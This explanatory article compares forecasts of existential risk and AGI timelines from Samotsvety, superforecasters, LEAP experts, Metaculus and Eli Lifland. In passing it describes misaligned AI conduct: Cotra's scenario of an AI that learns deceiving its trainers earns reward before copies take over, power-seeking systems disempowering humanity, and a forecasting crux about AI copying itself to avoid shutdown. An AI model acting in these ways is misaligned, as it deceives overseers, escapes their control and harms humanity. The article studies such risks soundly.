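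Good Judgment's 6% already includes futures in which humanity survives but loses most of its potential. It leaves out catastrophes after 2200 or without any loss of control. Lifland had said that misaligned takeover accounted for most of the risk. Even if it accounted for only half, that would leave 19%, again about three times as high. Differences in wording might explain more than half of the apparent sixfold or thirteenfold gap, but probably not all of it.

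### Where the disagreement lies

Good Judgment's superforecasters also considered Carlsmith's six premises, so their answers can be compared with Samotsvety's on each premise. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for the project. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them AI experts, first reviewed Carlsmith's report separately. Good Judgment then put its questions on a platform where they and other superforecasters could challenge each other, and reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023.

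Samotsvety never published its members' answers to the premises, but Lifland reviewed the same report and gave figures for the same deadline, 2070.

| Premise by 2070, assuming those above it | Good Judgment superforecasters | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS-AI becomes possible and affordable | 80% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 90% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build | 58% | 75% |
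| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 90% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 5% | 80% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 95% |
| All six multiplied together | 0.2% | 30% |

Nearly all the disagreement between the superforecasters and Lifland is about what happens after people start deploying APS-AI. Both think the world will probably be able to build such systems, will want to, and may well find them hard to make safe. The probabilities for these first three premises multiply to 42% for the superforecasters and 44% for Lifland, while those for the last three multiply to 0.5% and 68%, respectively.

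The superforecasters' medians for the individual premises multiply to 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%. Some of the gap is also about values, since Carlsmith regards the last premise, whether permanently losing power would be a catastrophe for humanity, as largely a matter of ethics. Without that premise, the superforecasters' medians imply about a 0.5% chance of disempowerment by 2070. By Lifland's account, almost all of Samotsvety's members seemed to give it at least 5% by the same date, a tenfold difference on a question worded almost identically.

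Lifland's reasons for the high numbers are the closest thing to a published rationale for the group's estimate. On the fourth premise, Lifland argued that if developers deploy one misaligned system they'll probably deploy many, because whatever made the first one hard to align will apply to the others. Lifland added that even if people are careful at first, the systems will keep getting smarter and more numerous. Lifland was also persuaded by Nate Soares, another reviewer of Carlsmith's report, who thought a dangerous system might not even need to look very safe, since the people in charge would be under pressure to convince themselves that it was. Soares gave the response to Covid as a reason not to expect competence.

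Lifland was also influenced by Cotra's scenario in which developers train an AI on many kinds of computer work using human feedback. The AI learns that deceiving its trainers earns more reward than honesty, and once many copies are in use, they take over. Lifland thought that exact scenario was unlikely, but found its outline plausible enough to be worrying. The main hopes Lifland mentioned were that weaker AI could help researchers align stronger AI, that a huge warning would alert people to the danger, and that killing everyone might be really hard.

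Lifland also thought that splitting the risk into steps leads people to underestimate it. A safe world is one in which nobody is likely to deploy a system that could disempower humanity. Reaching it requires every company and government able to build such a system to avoid deploying one, but people asked about a catastrophe tend to picture a single system and ask whether it goes wrong. Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good outcome would involve too many other issues, such as people misusing aligned AI. Lifland accepted that this made the task harder, but still wanted to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

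XPT teams also recorded arguments for lower risk, including that people would see the danger of giving AI control over critical systems, that regulation would work, and that humans would defend themselves. Some arguments applied mainly to extinction. One was that millions of people live in very remote places, where killing them would be difficult and an AI would have little reason to do it. This is a good reason to think extinction is less likely than takeover, but it gives little reason to think takeover itself is unlikely.

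### Selection, time and effort

The group's ties to effective altruism can't explain the whole gap, since the five members less engaged with the movement still put the chance of catastrophe at 23%, nearly four times Good Judgment's 6%. Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to explain it either. In Good Judgment's first round, the ten AI experts' median for catastrophe by 2070 was about 0.15%, no higher than the other reviewers'.

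Selection could still have affected the group's estimate in ways that the subgroup doesn't test. The founders chose members partly because their comments seemed sensible, and people tend to find comments sensible when they agree with them. A member later warned that small samples of good short-range forecasters can differ a lot on long-range questions, and gave Samotsvety and the XPT as an example.

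Another possible reason is that the XPT's participants didn't think about AI for long enough. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many of them hadn't met the arguments before and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Effort was uneven too. One participant recalled asking to withdraw, and finding it tedious to reword the same scepticism for slightly different questions. Peter McCluskey also wrote about taking part as a superforecaster. Michael Dickens, in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?*, thought McCluskey's experience fitted the suspicion that people with very low estimates don't understand the alignment problem, but conceded that this suspicion might be biased.

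I don't think lack of time explains much of the difference. Good Judgment's reviewers wrote reviews of Carlsmith's report, while some of Samotsvety's members had only skimmed it. The Forecasting Research Institute has also tested this explanation directly.

### What happened when the two sides talked

In April and May 2023 the institute ran what it called an adversarial collaboration between eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were all experts recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff and the effective altruism community. The participants read, forecast and debated over eight weeks, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project.

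Both groups' estimates barely changed. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments didn't account for all of that fall, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so the disagreement wasn't due to misunderstanding.

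The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either world GDP under $1 trillion a year or fewer than a million people alive. To check whether this mattered, the researchers also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The sceptics' median rose about eightfold, to 1%, but was still far below the concerned group's 32%.

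The sceptics and the concerned group both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates were much closer for a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low human well-being. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

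The researchers also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, the answer would narrow the median gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant by only about 1.2 points out of 22.7.

This disagreement reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the fact that less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, as many large mammals did when humans reached new continents. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory, since the historical record favours the other side.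 Another replied that this doesn't make theoretical arguments any more reliable, and that an argument's failure to persuade a group of good forecasters is a strong sign that it isn't good enough.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, give a less flattering explanation for the similar deadlock in the XPT. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

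Samotsvety's members are generalist forecasters, but their estimates are closer to those of the concerned experts. This suggests that estimates of AI risk depend more on a forecaster's starting assumptions than on skill at short-range forecasting. The two sides may also disagree less about what to do than about the probabilities. XPT superforecasters gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, and one sceptic in the collaboration wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

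### Later estimates

After September's survey, individual members gave estimates both higher and lower than the group's. Less than a week after publishing the group's forecasts, Lifland, in *Forecasting thread* (2022), gave about 50% for existential catastrophe from AI, ranging from 65% if AGI arrived before 2025 to 45% if it arrived after 2060. The thread didn't define AGI. The following January, Sempere gave a 10% probability of doom.

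The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public also answer many of the questions.

In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is just a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

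| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

*Introducing LEAP* reports that in an earlier wave, the average expert gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one 23%. An overall estimate for 2100 would therefore presumably fall between 2% and 10%, below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave in 2022 for a catastrophe of the same size. The two panels contain different people, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

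The rapid scenario is at least roughly as demanding as AGI (economic definition), and it arrives by 2030. Lifland had given a 60% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2030, six times the median expert's 10% for mass death. These are different outcomes, but the LEAP forecasters disagreed on a point that also divided Lifland and Good Judgment's superforecasters. In their written reasons, some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, while others doubted that people would react in time.

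## How do the group's AGI dates compare with later forecasts and with events?

Samotsvety's AGI dates weren't unusual when it published them. Its average year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2041, close to the 2040 that Metaculus forecasters gave in October 2022, while the XPT's superforecasters expected AGI much later. The Metaculus date has since moved about ten years earlier, but a large panel of experts still gives dates later than Samotsvety's. The table's newest figures come from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, as it stood in late 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers the eighth wave of LEAP.

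| When | Who | What counts as AGI | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–October 2022 | XPT superforecasters | The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050, 75% by 2100 |
| June–October 2022 | XPT superforecasters | "Advanced AI": one system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test and three other tests | 50% by 2060 |
| September 2022 | Samotsvety | AGI (economic definition) | 32% by late 2042, 73% by 2100 |
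| October 2022 | Metaculus forecasters | Four-part definition that includes robotics | 50% by 2040 |
| November 2022–February 2023 | XPT superforecasters, follow-up survey | AGI (economic definition) | 13% by 2070 |
| January 2023 | Samotsvety | AGI (Turing-test definition) | 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050, 81% by 2100 |
| February 2026 | Metaculus forecasters | Four-part definition | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
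| April–May 2026 | LEAP experts | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| April–May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | Same as LEAP experts | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Late 2026 | Metaculus forecasters | Four-part definition | 50% by April 2030 |

The group gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 1%. Part of that gap may come from how AGI was defined. The group used a Turing test, while the superforecasters were predicting when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. He might take years to accept that it does, or might set a higher bar than a Turing test. The forecasts for 2100 are much closer, at 81% for the group and 75% for the superforecasters, so the two disagreed mainly about how soon AGI would come.

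The XPT's question about "advanced AI" is the closest to the group's Turing-test definition. Besides passing the Turing test, the system must answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, nineteen years after Samotsvety's average, and the median of nine AI experts was 2046.

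In the follow-up survey, superforecasters gave AGI, under an economic definition, only a 13% chance by 2070. The same respondents had forecast advanced AI for 2060, so they expected AI to pass the Turing test long before it could transform the economy. If Samotsvety's members expected the same, the change of definition accounts for part of their move towards earlier dates.

The 13% isn't very reliable, though. As *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* points out, about 26% of superforecasters in the survey thought AGI by 2070 at least as likely as not, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years. Good Judgment's superforecasters later gave 40% for AGI by 2070.

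### Why LEAP's 2050 means the late 2050s

LEAP asked its panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. It then asked when this would happen, if it did. AGI here means a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

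The experts' median year of 2050 therefore assumes arrival before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. The overall probability reaches 50% when the probability given arrival before 2100 reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts put that conditional probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between the two reaches 62.5% in 2057 or 2058. This estimate is rough because the 80% and the years are medians of separate answers.

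With the same correction, the experts' forecast is a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, compared with Samotsvety's 63%. The correction would also move the superforecasters' date later than 2047. Some of the difference from Samotsvety could come from the wording, since a panel might be slow to agree that AGI exists. But LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, which should make the date earlier.

The panel's forecast on a shorter-term question was already lagging behind AI progress. The evaluator METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, based on how long they take a human expert. LEAP's experts expected the longest such task to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

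### The 80,000 Hours review

The careers charity 80,000 Hours compared the years by which five groups gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving. The years were 2026 for AI company leaders, 2027 for Metaculus forecasters in January 2025, about 2029 for Samotsvety, about 2032 for published AI researchers, and 2047 for the XPT's superforecasters. 80,000 Hours credits Samotsvety with an "extremely good forecasting track record" and more knowledge of AI than the XPT's superforecasters. It also warns that skill at near-term forecasting may not carry over to forecasting AGI, and that Samotsvety's members are more strongly selected for thinking AI is a big deal. It concludes that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, but that none of the forecasts is especially reliable.

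That is a fair judgement of the group, but the review misstates the group's definition of AGI. It lists Samotsvety and the XPT as using Metaculus's four-part definition. As The Decoder describes it, that definition requires a single system that passes an adversarial Turing test, has expertise in many fields, passes difficult intelligence tests and has robust robotic abilities. Samotsvety required only the Turing test, and the XPT's four criteria didn't include robotics either.

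The error matters because, as 80,000 Hours itself points out, robotics lags behind other kinds of AI. Someone who expects good robots to come last should give a later date for AGI as Metaculus defines it than for AGI as Samotsvety defines it. Metaculus forecasters gave an earlier one, so the two-year gap in the review understates how much sooner they expected AI progress than the group did. But Metaculus's dates haven't moved steadily in one direction. As of February 2026 they were two years later than a year before, and then the 50% date moved from 2033 to April 2030.

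### Lifland's later dates

Eli Lifland now forecasts with the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists, for each of his forecasts since 2021, the year by which he gave AGI a 50% chance. The project now defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which it calls top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI. The older entries use looser definitions. All the entries are Lifland's personal forecasts, not Samotsvety aggregates.

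| When | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on two AI benchmarks, MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | He no longer remembers exactly, but probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly, time spent around people with earlier dates |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from a forecasting model, and higher scores than he expected on a test of AI research skills |
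| April 2025 | 2031 | Finished versions of that model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and "downlift" (AI tools slowing programmers down) |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | 2035 | No further change |
| April 2026 | about mid-2033 | Coding agents were improving faster than expected |

In 2021, when his median for AGI was 2060, Lifland discounted the views of people in AI safety because he thought the field attracted people who expected AGI soon. By mid-2024 his forecast was moving toward theirs, partly because he spent time with them. That may have been reasonable if they knew things he didn't, but the selection effects that worried Samotsvety would influence a forecast in the same way.

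The April 2026 change relied heavily on METR's measurements. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland revised his estimate of how quickly the length of task AI could handle was doubling, from every 5.5 months to every 4.5. At the new rate, that length grows more than sixfold a year, instead of about four and a half times.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they relied less on METR's task lengths because it was unclear how long a task AI would have to handle before a company could do without human programmers. They preferred to estimate how much AI already speeds programmers up and extrapolate from that.

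In November the dates moved much further. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by then had been less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's own model. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then predicted that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

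Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR's report concerns only the automation of AI research. AI that excels at improving AI might still need data from other fields to match the best experts in them, and collecting it could take a long time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was closer to Lifland's view. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and worried that some people were overreacting.

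Lifland's median moved four years later between April and November 2025, mostly because he changed his models, and has since moved earlier again. The group's date of 2041 falls between his medians as of July 2022 and January 2024. Other members may have changed their minds as much as he did or hardly at all, so his newer dates don't show what the group would forecast now.

### Which forecasters underestimated AI?

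By September 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
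| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters, who gave the later dates for AGI, were also more surprised by AI progress. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual participants in both groups did no better than simple extrapolation of existing trends.

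In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found a similar pattern in more recent forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent thought AI wouldn't solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd also underestimated progress himself, expecting AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September.

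This evidence favours Samotsvety's earlier dates only indirectly, because the group published no forecasts for these benchmarks alongside its dates. Lifland had already underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, the two benchmarks that most surprised the superforecasters. Unlike them, he moved his dates earlier in response.

High benchmark scores also don't mean that AI can replace workers across the economy. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026. That is a reason to be cautious about applying the benchmark results to AGI (economic definition), even if they support earlier dates for AGI (Turing-test definition).

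The results are even weaker evidence about risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between XPT participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Someone can also be right that AI will soon be very capable and wrong about whether it will seize power. Lifland, for instance, disagreed with Good Judgment's superforecasters mostly about what happens after people deploy dangerous systems, which a mathematics benchmark doesn't test.

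### Has AGI arrived?

On average, Samotsvety's forecasters gave a 10% chance that AGI, as defined by a Turing test, would arrive by 2026. By late 2026, AI had met some of the definition's conditions, but not clearly all of them.

The best-known recent result is a study that the journal *PNAS* published in May 2026. Popular AI's *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (2026) reports that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when researchers told it to play a carefully written character. According to InternetUA's *73% людей не розпізнали ШІ* (2026), each judge chatted by text for five minutes with a model and a human volunteer, then had to decide which was which. Judges picked Meta's Llama 3.1 as the human 56% of the time and GPT-4o only 21%, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

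Each judge in this study talked with only one human at a time, so the group's pass mark simplifies to at least half the judges picking the AI as the human. GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 both passed by that simplified rule.

However, the human opponents were ordinary volunteers, much weaker than the top-5% human with access to experts that Samotsvety's definition required. The successful models also played a young, very online introvert who wrote in slang and short, unfinished sentences. That character gives a judge little evidence in five minutes, but would probably be less convincing in a long conversation next to someone trying hard to prove they are human. The January definition set no minimum length, but a five-minute chat hardly seems to fit its spirit.

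Matching the experts' knowledge is probably no longer the main obstacle, given results like those on FrontierMath. It's less clear whether a system can avoid the small giveaways that Sempere expected to remain even after it became practically useful. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges on tasks including conversation, word association and describing images. Their paper's title, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, suggests the gap between humans and AI had narrowed but not closed. A system capable of passing the full test counts even if nobody gives it the test, so one could exist before anyone knows it.

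The Remote Labor Index is more relevant to the economic definition. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is a large improvement in thirteen months, but the agent still fell short on most projects, and the index covers only remote freelance work.

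People who follow AI closely still disagree about how far off AGI is. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. By "minimal AGI" he means roughly the cognitive abilities of a typical person. The same month, in a debate Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. His median is a year earlier than Samotsvety's average 50% year, though full automation is a much more demanding standard than a Turing test.

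### What one outcome can show

If AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2026, that won't show that the group's 10% was too high. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 10% chance, about nine in ten of them don't happen. AGI arrives at most once, so nobody can check this forecast against a long series of similar ones.

A single outcome can still favour one forecaster over another, but how strongly depends on the outcome. Suppose one person gives AGI by 2030 a 31% chance, as Samotsvety did, and another gives it 1%. If AGI arrives by then, the first person gave that outcome 31 times as much probability, which is strong evidence in their favour. If it doesn't, the second person gave that outcome 99% and the first gave it 69%, which favours the second by a factor of only about 1.4. For AGI by 2026, with forecasts of 10% and 1%, the factor favouring the second person if it doesn't arrive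 is 1.1.

If AGI does not arrive by the end of 2026, the group's forecast for 2030 would also fall, from 31% to about 23%. Of the original 31 percentage points, 10 were for 2026 or earlier, which leaves 21 out of the remaining 90. This calculation doesn't account for anything else that has happened since January 2023. Metaculus forecasters, who have considered the later progress, now give about a 50% chance of AGI by April 2030, under a definition that also requires robotics.
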